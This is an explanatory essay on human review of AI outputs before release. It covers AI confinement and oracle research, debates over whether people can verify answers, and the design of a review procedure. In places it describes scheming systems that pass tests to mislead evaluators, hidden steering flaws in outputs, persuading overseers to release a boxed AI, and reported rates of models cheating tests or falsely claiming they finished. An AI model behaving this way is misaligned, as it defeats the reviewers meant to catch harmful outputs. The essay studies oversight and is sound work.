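# Vetting AI outputs before they are distributed: human review as a form of AI oversight

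## What does it mean to vet AI outputs before they are distributed?

Vetting AI outputs before distribution is a proposal for keeping advanced AI systems under human supervision. People read what a system has produced and decide whether to release it to users. The idea comes from older thinking about how to isolate a powerful machine from the world, and the process resembles quality control in a factory, where an inspector checks products before they are sold.

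Suppose a firm of bridge engineers asks an AI system how to pour concrete in freezing weather. The system recommends an additive, gives a dose and explains the chemistry. Before the engineers see the answer, it goes to a reviewer, a materials specialist who works for the company that runs the system. She checks the dose against published trials and considers whether the additive suits the job. If she finds no problems, she releases the answer. If the dose is outside the range that laboratories have tested, she holds the answer and asks a colleague for a second review or a small test pour. If the system has recommended calcium chloride, she rejects the answer, because calcium chloride makes cold concrete set faster but also corrodes the steel bars in a bridge deck.

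The reviewer in this example works at a review gate, a point between an AI system and its users where someone releases, holds or rejects each output. Distribution means passing an output to anyone outside the team that vets it. A reviewer who forwards an unvetted answer to a friend in another department has distributed it. A company that lets its own programmers use a new system's output for a month before the public gets access has also distributed that output.

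A gate can fail by letting through something harmful or wrong, which is a false release, or by stopping something harmless and correct, which is a false hold. A tired reviewer who passes the calcium chloride answer makes a false release, and one who blocks sound advice about a chloride-free additive because she has never heard of it makes a false hold. "Harmful" and "wrong" are separate grounds for stopping an output, since a fact-checker would find no mistake in accurate instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Reducing one kind of failure also tends to increase the other. A reviewer could eliminate false releases by rejecting every output, but then there would be no reason to run the system.

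### How a gate differs from other safeguards

Most AI developers rely first on training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they preferred. Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a model trained this way may still be capable of unacceptable outputs even if it doesn't produce them, and that a user who can retrain the model may reverse the effect. Reviewing outputs before release is useful whatever the training has achieved, because the reviewer judges the answer itself. Manheim and Homewood grant that limits set in advance can be harder to ensure than having a person review and approve each output, but add that a system's speed or the cost of paying people sometimes leaves such limits as the only option.

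A filter on users' questions acts before the system has produced anything. It can block a request for help with a weapon, but it would not have helped in the concrete example, because the defect was in the answer to an innocent question.

Approving an agent's actions is more like a review gate, and people easily confuse the two. An agent is an AI system that takes steps of its own, such as running programs or sending messages, and its supervisor approves or blocks a step before it happens. Manheim and Homewood say that a live supervisor must understand the system and its outputs, and be able to intervene before the damage occurs. Supervisors often can't meet the first requirement for changes to a complex program's code, they say, because even its developers frequently do not know what a change will do. A review gate relieves the time pressure on any single answer, since text does nothing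 while it waits for review, but it gives the reviewer no extra understanding. When the output is program code, or a laboratory procedure that someone will follow exactly, approving the text comes very close to approving the act.

Monitoring after release means watching for errors and misuse once people have the output, then repairing what one can. It is useful only if repair is possible. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a bank that misses a fraud as it happens but notices in time to reverse the transaction. Similarly, wrong advice about concrete can be corrected before the concrete sets. The case for reviewing outputs before release is strongest when the harm can't be undone, as with instructions for a weapon that are already circulating.

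Manheim and Homewood propose terms for sorting these measures. They reviewed the literature on management and AI and found that writers use "control" and "oversight" loosely, often as synonyms, and that the same confusion appears in regulation such as the European Union's AI Act. They propose keeping "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's use to prevent failures, and using "oversight" for what happens afterwards and for policy and governance work. Under these definitions, training and question filters are control, while most monitoring after release is oversight.

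The review gate is harder to classify, as one of their examples shows. They describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can treat the machine and the inspector as separate, in which case the inspector performs oversight by correcting the machine's mistakes afterwards. One can also treat them as a single system, with the inspector as one of its controls. They let management choose, provided that somebody states clearly which method of supervision is in use and what it is for. For a review gate, the single-system view seems better, because what matters is what reaches users, and nothing has reached them when the reviewer decides. The gate is therefore a form of control in this vocabulary, although the everyday phrase "human oversight" also covers it.

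Vetting is a control only if it can stop an output from being distributed. Manheim and Homewood use the phrase "veneer of human oversight" for arrangements in which a person has to approve a decision a computer has already made and has no real room to disagree. A company that employs reviewers but expects them to pass everything by the end of the day has this kind of arrangement, because its reviewers can't stop any output.

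### Where the idea comes from

Part of the background is computer security, where Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" in 1973, the problem of ensuring that a program working on private data does not pass the data on to anyone else. The philosopher David Chalmers raised a related problem for AI in 2010. He considered running an advanced AI in a sealed simulated world so that people could study it before deciding whether to give it access to the real one. He concluded that a truly leakproof system of this kind "is impossible, or at least pointless". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes this remark as typical of researchers' views on confinement in general. The difficulty is that people who watch the simulated world learn from it, and what they learn affects what they do.

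*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defines this more exactly, describing a contained machine as one that computes a function φ, from strings of symbols to strings of symbols, under two conditions. The way the machine carries out the computation must not leak classified information, and neither must the output φ(σ) for any input σ on which φ has a value. If all information about the real world counts as classified, a machine that meets both conditions cannot help with any real problem, so a useful machine has to give up some containment.

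One can think of a review gate as relaxing that containment's condition on outputs, so that some information gets out, but only after a person has read it. The gate doesn't help with the condition on the computation itself, because a reviewer would never see a leak through the physical behaviour of the hardware.

In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) named Chalmers's problem the "AI confinement problem". He reviewed existing solutions and their shortcomings, then proposed a protocol that relies partly on restricting the questions people may ask. He hoped only that the protocol might delay the harmful effects of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, while people benefited from the system. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he wrote that secure long-term confinement is unlikely and that he hoped to give researchers "a little more time" to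 find a permanent solution.

*On Controllability of AI* also reports a mathematical argument against containment, by Alfonseca and colleagues. They define a function Harm(R, D) that tells whether running a program R on data D will harm people, and they prove that no algorithm can compute it for every R and every D. A program could be built to run another program to its end and only then do harm. Anyone who could always predict the harm could also always predict whether the other program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can do that. The result is correct, but it is a weaker objection to human review than it might appear, because it concerns arbitrary programs, as *On Controllability of AI* notes. A reviewer has one finite answer to judge, and she may hold back anything she is unsure about. She will therefore hold back some harmless answers, most often when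 the answer is itself a program.

The work closest to the present proposal is on oracle AI, an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) worried that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future. They noted that solving this problem in general had proved harder than expected, so they asked how well people could control a system that only answers questions. They criticised each of the available methods and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous".

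In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, Armstrong (2013) explains why an oracle is worth pursuing even though it might persuade people to release it. He argues that imperfect precautions still help, and that a well-designed box at least rules out every physical means of escape. Other precautions can be added, including limits on how much the oracle may say and tests of whether it behaves well.

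Armstrong's more original argument is that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would have to put its own values into the machine. But they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Describing accurate answers also takes much less information than describing human values, so Armstrong expects a safe oracle to be far easier to build.

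Armstrong's approach of keeping values out works for the machine but not for the decision to release its answers. Libertarians and communists may agree on whether an answer is accurate and still disagree about whether anyone should have it. Once reviewers may stop an accurate answer because it is harmful, somebody has to decide what counts as harm, and that judgment depends on the values of the people who control release.

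In the companion paper, Armstrong calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs, while the joint paper says only that they might be. The more cautious wording seems right. Taking away a machine's means of acting cannot make the machine itself more dangerous, but people may trust and rely on a boxed machine more than a free one. Armstrong lists dependence on the oracle among the dangers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of superintelligence, objects to the idea that answering questions is passive. As pedrochaves and colleagues summarise him, an intelligent oracle has to select correct beliefs from a vast number of incorrect ones, and a process that does this already has a goal. More computing power and control over more of the world would both serve that goal. The objection shows that banning a system from acting does not remove its goals, but whether every question-answering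 system pursues its goal beyond the question in front of it is an empirical matter that the argument cannot settle. Keep The Future Human, a more recent essay that calls for preventing the development of full artificial general intelligence, still expects "huge utility" from passive oracles.

The people who ask an oracle questions may also be the ones who use its answers, in which case nobody reviews the answers before they are used. The proposal to vet outputs adds a separate team to do that review, and it applies equally to ordinary AI systems and superintelligent ones.

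### Error and unintended aims

Who should be on the reviewing team depends on what the team is meant to catch. An AI system may make a mistake that serves no aim, such as overlooking the steel in the bridge deck or misreading a unit in a table. Its output may also reflect aims that its makers did not intend, in which case any flaws would tend to favor those aims.

Unintended aims can appear without malice. A system trained on the approval of human raters may learn to produce whatever wins approval, which only partly overlaps with the truth. Developers cannot easily look inside the system to check. Armstrong observes that it is much easier to teach a system safe behaviour through reinforcement learning than to write out the desired goal in full, but much harder to verify afterwards what the system has learned.

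Catching ordinary errors takes a subject expert with enough time and access to the literature. More reviewers also help: if two reviewers each miss one bad answer in five, and their misses are independent, only one bad answer in twenty-five gets past both. But Manheim and Homewood argue that further review helps only when reviewers miss things because they are fallible, not when they lack the understanding to recognise a certain kind of failure. For example, three bridge engineers who have never heard of chloride corrosion are no more likely to recognise it than one.

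If the system has unintended aims, the arithmetic no longer holds, because the reviewers' misses are no longer independent. A system whose training has favoured outputs that get past reviewers will tend to produce flaws that all of them overlook. The output may also contain no error for an expert to find. Armstrong mentions useful technology with a hidden defect that nobody can detect, and answers that steer human development in a particular direction even though the oracle may say very little at a time. In the concrete example, the system might give a correct list of suitable additives but always put first the one that creates the most need to consult it again.

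A materials specialist who checked that list line by line would approve it, because each line is correct. To catch the problem, a reviewer has to consider that an opponent may have written the answer and ask what would happen if people acted on it. It also helps if the reviewer has no stake in the result, since an engineer with a bridge to finish has good reasons to want the answer released.

A reviewer usually cannot tell from a single bad answer which threat she is facing. A recommendation of calcium chloride reads the same whether the system overlooked the steel or its training somehow gave it a reason to favour corroded bridges. The difference can show only across many answers, when the mistakes are consistently in the same direction. A team that deletes rejected outputs therefore destroys its best evidence about the system that produced them.

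## Why vet outputs, and which answers can people check?

The case for reviewing AI outputs before release rests on four premises: releasing an output is often irreversible, a reviewer can judge an output without knowing the AI system's aims, a few experts can protect many users, and checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Most of the dispute is about the last premise, because review can't protect users if reviewers can't tell good answers from bad ones.

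### What a release makes permanent

Nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once they are circulating, but someone usually notices a wrong train time or a badly translated menu and easily corrects it. Only a minority of outputs could do harm that can't be undone after release, and the value of vetting depends on how much reviewers concentrate on that minority.

Suppose a share p of outputs is bad (the base rate), each bad output does harm H if nobody repairs it, and repairs after release undo a share r of that harm. Without review before release, the expected harm per output is p × H × (1 − r). Reviewers who stop a share d of the bad outputs (the detection rate) prevent p × d × H × (1 − r) of harm per output, minus the cost of their time and of the good answers they hold back. For example, suppose one output in a thousand is bad, each bad output does £1 million of harm if unrepaired,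 and reviewers stop half of them. For the same reading cost, review then prevents £500 of harm per output if repair is impossible, but only £50 if repairs undo nine tenths of the harm.

Correcting mistakes after release also teaches people what to look for. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that science has progressed despite much poor judgment, because later work exposes earlier errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, an idea physicists gave up after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, cannot safely rely on this process. If researchers wrongly conclude that a new system is safe, someone may release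 it before anyone finds the mistake. Review before release is therefore most valuable when a release is irreversible, because reviewers have had the least chance to learn from mistakes in such cases.

### Judging an answer without knowing the motive

A supervisor who had to establish an AI system's aims before using its answers might wait a long time. Vetting each answer before it is released appears to avoid this problem, because a correct answer, such as the right dose of a concrete additive, is correct whatever led the system to give it.

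In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can work through its claims, or find out who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. Most real evaluation mixes the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is so detailed and consistent. This is good evidence only because Bob probably couldn't invent a false story of that quality, though a superintelligent Bob could. In another, a manager's code review catches an employee's innocent mistakes but would miss a deliberately hidden bug, so the manager also relies on a belief about the employee's honesty.

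A reviewer can therefore ignore motives only when her test would give the same result no matter who wrote the answer. A trial pour of concrete is such a test, at least for how fast the concrete sets. But many of the signs that readers use every day depend on who wrote the answer. Fluent prose and full references used to suggest that an author had made an effort, because they were hard to fake, but a language model can produce both about as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

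When people can't check an answer directly, evidence about the process that produced it can partly make up for this. Carlsmith suggests training a system on physics problems that people can mark, then testing it on harder ones that they can still mark, to estimate how it will do on problems they can't. He also sees promise in methods for inspecting a system's internal workings. But a scheming system, one that covertly pursues its own aims, could behave well during the tests to mislead the testers. Carlsmith thinks that getting good research out of such a system would probably require strong evaluation of the outputs themselves. So if a system may be hostile, a reviewer should release only answers that she can test without relying on the system's honesty.

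### A few experts for many users

If a review takes L hours and N people use the answer, the review takes L/N hours per user. Twenty hours spent reviewing medical guidance for 100,000 patients is less than a second per patient. Twenty hours spent on one engineer's question about a bridge protect that engineer and the people who cross it. The third premise therefore supports vetting outputs that people publish or reuse, but gives little support for vetting private conversations, where every answer is new. Wide use also increases the harm from a poor review, because an error the reviewer misses in the medical guidance reaches all 100,000 patients.

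Someone also has to find the experts. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) argues that it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a charlatan or a confident fool. He quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who said that people who aren't good programmers can't tell who the good ones are. In medicine or structural engineering, licences and long public records make experts easier to identify. In a field without them, a company that vets outputs before release may choose its reviewers by reputation and never learn that it chose badly.

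### Choosing questions with checkable answers

For much useful work, checking a result is easier than producing it. How much easier varies a great deal between questions, and the people who vet an AI's outputs can choose which questions to ask. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advise preferring questions whose answers people can check independently, reverse if they go wrong, and understand. They contrast asking an oracle AI for a better bulldozer with asking it for a redesigned world economy.

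The bulldozer does well because engineers can build one and measure how much earth it moves in a day, without relying on anything the oracle told them. They can also stop using it if it tips over on slopes, and the drawings show steel parts and hydraulics of a kind they have worked with for years. Nobody can test the economic plan without applying it to the real world economy. Firms that close during the changeover won't reopen if the planners later admit a mistake, and no economist could follow the plan's effects through every market.

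An answer can have one of these properties without the others. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a full explanation of how they work, so people can check an answer that they don't understand. A biologist might understand a proposal to release modified mosquitoes but have no way to get them back. When one property is missing, reviewers can ask for more of another. They can ask for longer trials if nobody knows the mechanism, or for a much better understanding of it if nobody can reverse the result.

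Reviewers who approve each part of an economic plan separately have not checked the whole plan, because the parts affect one another. This limits what a company can gain by splitting the question about the economy into smaller ones, such as how to shorten delays at a port or how to collect a particular tax, even though each smaller question is easier to check and closer to the bulldozer example.

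The advice also limits how useful a very capable system can be. People would probably have designed a better bulldozer themselves before long, and the main reason to build such a system is to get answers they could not have found.

### Can a checkable answer be a decisive one?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this drawback makes the approach useless for the problem he cares about most. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone, he discusses "pivotal acts", which are actions big enough to stop anybody from destroying the world with an unsafe AI. He argues that if people can't carry out a pivotal act today, an AI's plan for one must rely on facts that the AI has worked out and people haven't, so people can't predict everything the plan will do. They could trace all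 its effects in advance only if the AI were much weaker than humans in the relevant field. Yudkowsky concludes that human checking can't make a pivotal output safe to act on.

He compares the checkers to people in the thirteenth century who are shown the design of an air conditioner. They could study it and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on regularities in nature that they don't know. He adds that a system aware of its own situation could choose its visible outputs to deceive people, including about how intelligent it is.

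Yudkowsky here confuses not knowing something in advance with being unable to confirm it. Mathematicians regularly confirm proofs that they could not have found. People in the thirteenth century could also have confirmed a good deal about the machine by building it and holding a hand in front of it, though this would not have shown them what else it does. Around 1930, engineers replaced the toxic gases in refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither poisonous nor flammable in ordinary use. Chemists did not warn until 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Yudkowsky is right to worry about side effects, and about plans that people get only one chance to carry out. His argument is weaker for answers that people can try on a small scale, and no human invention has met his requirement that someone trace all the effects beforehand.

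Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, replied within days in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), calling the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, checking is "much, much easier" than producing in almost every field. He states this, like most of his disagreements, without argument, but examples are easy to find. Anyone can run programs on a new graphics chip to see how fast it is, although very few firms could design one. Einstein took years to develop general relativity, but other physicists could check it against the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight in far less time.

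Christiano also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single pivotal act. AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, by contributing to alignment research and helping to demonstrate the risks convincingly. He expects them to be useful for suggesting and criticizing ideas well before they are capable of catastrophe. If he is right, reviewers will face a large number of smaller answers, many of which they can test, rather than one world-saving plan that they must accept or refuse. But he concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so experience won't force them to solve it until too late. He also concedes that for some of the highest-level questions, people will have to depend on careful reasoning instead of feedback.

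Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding one. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, is an example. A reader can check a completed grid quickly, but no known method fills in every large grid quickly.

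This supports Christiano only where somebody has written down exactly what counts as a solution, which nobody has done for a sound economic policy. It also doesn't cover cases where the author chooses the problem. Anyone with a computer can instantly multiply two very large primes, but nobody can practically recover them from the product alone with today's computers. Someone who hides a flaw in a design has a similar advantage, because they know where it is and the reviewer has to search for it.

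### Knowing what to ask

Wentworth disagrees with Christiano for a different reason. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), his best guess is that most of their other differences follow from their disagreement about how easy it is to check solutions. His earlier essay on outsourcing explains why he doubts that checking is easy. It opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client thinks he is saying it is possible in principle.

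Wentworth argues that people who ask an AI system for work they couldn't do themselves are in the client's position. He imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it just proposed. The model produces the kind of text that usually follows such a question on the internet. A colleague with tools for inspecting the model reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, and their manager decides to trust the answer. None of them notices that the answer has no particular connection to what the plan would do. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler than this. Trial and error doesn't help because people don't fix failures they haven't noticed.

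Better design could prevent some of these mistakes. Wentworth retells a story about an aeroplane whose pilots kept accidentally retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was next to an identical one for the flaps. Putting a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. But whoever designs a reviewer's screen has to know which mistakes reviewers are likely to make, and that takes expertise in the subject. Wentworth would prefer the client to learn the subject. He expects even partial knowledge to help in proportion to how much the client learns, although he doubts that anyone will soon have full expertise in aligning systems much more intelligent than people.

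In a review beneath the essay, a reader objects that it neglects the main source of hope, which is that people can understand an idea more easily than invent it. Otherwise, someone who had solved alignment would find it no easier to convince others than someone with a wrong solution. The reader still wants outsourcing to proceed one step at a time, with long reflection on each proposal and strong protection against deception.

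Much of this disagreement comes from picturing different reviewers. Christiano appeals to research and development, where people who know the field judge each other's work, while Wentworth describes a client who doesn't know the field. A structural engineer can check a bridge design that she could not have produced, but a city councillor can't. The remaining dispute is about how well anyone can check work in a field that has no such experts. A company doesn't have to settle that dispute before acting, because it can decline to answer questions in any field where it has no competent reviewer.

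### Why people check some fields better than others

Carlsmith sorts fields by how people evaluate work in them. In some, people try to improve a number, such as a measure of how accurately a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, in which he includes mathematics as well as biology and physics, experts also ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted. They still have a good record of agreement and progress, which he attributes to experiments that test their ideas and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. Conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debates, lacks both. People can only think and argue about its questions, and their disagreements are widespread and persistent.

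This scheme classifies work by the evidence available to the checker at the time. Relativity took great conceptual originality, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test it. A prediction about 2040 also has a definite answer, but no one can check the prediction against it now. Carlsmith regards much alignment research as normal science because researchers can run experiments on AI models quickly and examine their internal workings. He worries more about arguments that a system is safe and about overall strategies, which both rest partly on conceptual judgment. Researchers already disagree about which existing work of this kind is good.

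Bowkis and colleagues refine the distinction by calling a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it doesn't. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, few people could state exactly what makes a photograph show a bus, but nearly everyone can tell when it does. The hard tasks to supervise are fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about a system's behaviour in the world.

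Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make errors on these tasks that are harder to spot than human errors, even if the systems are not scheming. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Other errors may be ones that no person would make. For example, a research agent might give the file containing a test for scheming a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. They also cite the developers' own 2026 reports on how models respond to impossible coding tasks. By default, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45 per cent of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent. These figures show that pressure to appear successful can produce false outputs without any long-term plan, but because the tasks were impossible, they don't measure how often ordinary outputs are false. Bowkis and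 colleagues add that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but may not be able to as the tasks become harder to verify.

Their other concern is how people combine answers, which explains why splitting a large question into small ones doesn't always work. They imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that a new system is not scheming, but that all depend on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each paper had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the shared theory had a 10 per cent chance of being false, and all ten papers failed with it, the chance would be at least one in ten. Even if a reviewer checked every paper competently and released it with an honest statement of its uncertainty, a reader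 who combined them would still be badly misled. Someone reviewing the outputs therefore has to keep track of the assumptions that separate outputs share.

### Five kinds of answer

The examples below are ordered roughly from the answers reviewers can check best to those they can check worst. The times assume a competent reviewer who is trying hard, but reviewers in experiments don't always meet that standard.

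**A mathematical proof** contains almost everything its reviewer needs. She checks whether each step follows from earlier ones, and it doesn't matter who wrote it or why. This may take a specialist an afternoon for a short proof, but it can take years for a long one. A panel of twelve referees worked for about four years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and reported that they were 99 per cent certain of it. Software can do the checking if someone first writes the proof in a formal language. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a gap in it. The errors most likely to survive good checking are in the choice of theorem. A proof that a code is secure may be correct at every step but assume that an attacker sees only the encrypted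 messages. A real attacker can also time how long the computer takes to encrypt them, and users discover the problem when someone breaks in.

A reviewer can run thousands of automatic tests on **a program** in minutes, but they cover very little of what the program might do. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years. The reviewer therefore has to read the code as well, which takes about a working week for a program of 10,000 lines, at a few hundred lines an hour. Reviewers catch many mistakes this way, but they often miss faults that appear only in rare conditions or that someone has hidden on purpose. In 2014 security researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, encryption software that a large share of websites used. A reviewer had approved the change that introduced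 it two years earlier, and anyone could have read the code since then. A reviewer can reduce the danger by first releasing a program to a closed test system, where she can still switch it off.

Reviewers can establish very little about **a drug candidate** by reading about it. A chemist can tell within days whether the molecule is plausible and whether it resembles a known poison. Laboratory tests of whether it acts on its target take weeks or months, animal studies take longer, and human trials usually take years. The laboratory has to count as part of the vetting team, because otherwise sending it the molecule would already be distribution. Even a successful trial leaves rare harms undetected. If a side effect strikes a share q of patients, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives q ≈ 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no case of liver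 failure is still compatible with a rate of one in a thousand, which would mean a thousand cases among a million users. Harms that develop slowly or affect people excluded from the trial also appear late. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

A reviewer can examine **an economic forecast** in a day or two. She can confirm the data and the arithmetic, and apply the same method to past years to see how well it would have done. The AI system may have learned what happened in those years during training, so a fair test uses only events from after its training data ends, as Carlsmith recommends for research on forecasting. These checks can't establish whether the present forecast is right. She could wait to find out, but a forecast for next year is useless once the year is over.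 If the forecast gives a probability, even waiting may not be enough, because a 70 per cent chance of a recession is consistent with no recession. It takes roughly fifty separate forecasts to distinguish reliably between a forecaster whose "70 per cent" events happen 70 per cent of the time and one whose "70 per cent" events happen half the time. Releasing a forecast can also change the result. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers who read the prediction may withdraw their money and make it fail.

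**A political strategy** is the hardest output to check. Suppose a government asks how to win public support for a pension reform. In a few days, reviewers can check the factual claims and the legal position, and look at whether similar campaigns have worked elsewhere. A survey or a pilot in one town might take a few months, and would test the slogans better than the strategy, because opponents will respond differently to the real campaign. Nobody can rerun the same year with another strategy to compare the results. More time doesn't solve the problem, because the reviewers disagree partly about what would count as success. Some may regard a strategy that wins by frightening pensioners as harmful even if it works exactly as intended. Deciding whether to release the strategy therefore takes political judgment as well as fact-checking. If the campaign failed after release, reviewers would still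 disagree about whether the advice was bad or the ministers followed it badly.

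## How would a review gate work?

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI system how to switch a patient from morphine to methadone, another opioid painkiller, and the system gives a fixed ratio between the two doses. The ratio is about right for patients on low doses of morphine, but those on high doses need proportionally much less methadone, and following the ratio could kill them. The company that runs the system wants to block this answer without also blocking hundreds of sound ones. It can copy much of its review procedure from people who already check work before releasing it, such as radiologists, journal editors, software engineers and fact-checkers.

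### Intake, sorting and first screening

When the question comes in, the company records it, along with who asked and why. Reviewers need some of this background, since a table of conversion ratios that would be harmless in a history of medicine is dangerous in a reply to someone with a patient waiting. They don't need the hospital's name, and they might be more lenient if they knew the hospital was the company's largest customer.

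Staff or software then sort the question by how much harm a bad answer could do. A question about methadone dosing goes into a class that requires review by a specialist, while a menu translation may need only an automatic check. A question that fits no class should go into the strictest one until somebody decides where it belongs. Because a harmless question can produce a dangerous answer, anyone who handles the answer later should be able to move it into a stricter class but not a more lenient one.

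Next, software screens the answer, usually with an output classifier, a model that scores another model's output and can block it automatically. The company chooses the score at which an answer goes to a person, but the same threshold can produce very different amounts of work. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to check AI systems in public services, one threshold sent between 0.9 and 41.0 per cent of outputs to human review, depending on how the experimenters had configured the system, though the way they extracted the scores may explain part of the spread. At 10,000 answers a day, that range is 90 to 4,100 answers. A promise that a person will check uncertain answers therefore means little unless the company also says how many answers that is.

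The company must also decide whether reviewers see the software's verdict. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes that they shouldn't. Three language models score each manuscript, and the human reviewers never see the scores, the models' reasons or the threshold. They do know that the manuscript has passed, which may make them less careful. A company could avoid this by mixing flagged and unflagged answers in one unlabelled queue. But reviewers would then not see the reason for a flag, such as an unusually high dose, and so wouldn't know where to look. A reviewer could judge independently and still use the software's reasons by recording one verdict before reading them and another afterwards.

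### Independent human review

The reviewer for the methadone answer, a specialist in pain medicine, works out from the question what dose she would recommend before she opens the answer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) discusses this precaution for people who oversee AI systems in general. A judge who sees a computer's high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit the score, and deciding before seeing the score avoids this. A reviewer could not do the same for a forty-page report, but could still write down beforehand what a good report would have to contain.

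She also needs material to check the answer against. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a long review of how to run AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) separates explanations of why an output might be right from practical ways to discover that it is wrong. If an AI system changes how a program retries a failed task, a paragraph about the benefits of the change is only an explanation. A test that simulates a failure can show whether the program ever stops retrying. To check the methadone answer, she could use published conversion tables and a calculator that applies the system's ratio to a patient on a very high dose.

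A second reviewer then repeats the work. The company can save money by matching the number of reviews to the reviewers' experience. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes how 14 people vetted test tasks for AI agents. One review from a senior team member was enough, but two were required from juniors. Accepting two junior reviews in place of a senior one is reasonable only if the juniors make different mistakes.

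The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied 1.1 million women in England, where two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. At some centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8 per cent if they couldn't. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

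In a gate, a second reviewer who can see that the first held an answer might therefore be more likely to hold it too, and the company would never learn that an independent reviewer would have released it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the centres may have differed in other ways. First readers, whom no earlier decision could have influenced, also recalled fewer women at centres where their colleagues couldn't see their decisions. Cooper and colleagues also found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected. But hiding the first verdict takes almost no effort, so a company has little reason not to do it.

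### When reviewers disagree or don't reply

When reviewers disagree, the simplest rule is to stop the answer if any one of them holds it. Another is to ask a third reviewer, which *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes as the European standard for mammograms. According to the same paper, using a third reviewer reduces the number of women recalled while missing very few additional cancers.

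How often the third reviewer has to step in depends on the subject. English readers who couldn't see each other's decisions disagreed about 3.6 per cent of women. Disagreement seems far more common when people judge prose. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), two people reviewed 144 records of AI-written marketing content and disagreed 120 times about whether something broke a rule, although one record could contain several disagreements. A third reviewer settled the disputes without seeing the earlier scores.

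The social media platform X uses a more elaborate rule for Community Notes, short corrections that appear beneath misleading posts. Since September 2025 it has let AI systems propose notes, but volunteers still decide which ones the public sees. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out the reasons for this arrangement and give the formula that predicts how user u will rate note n:

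r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

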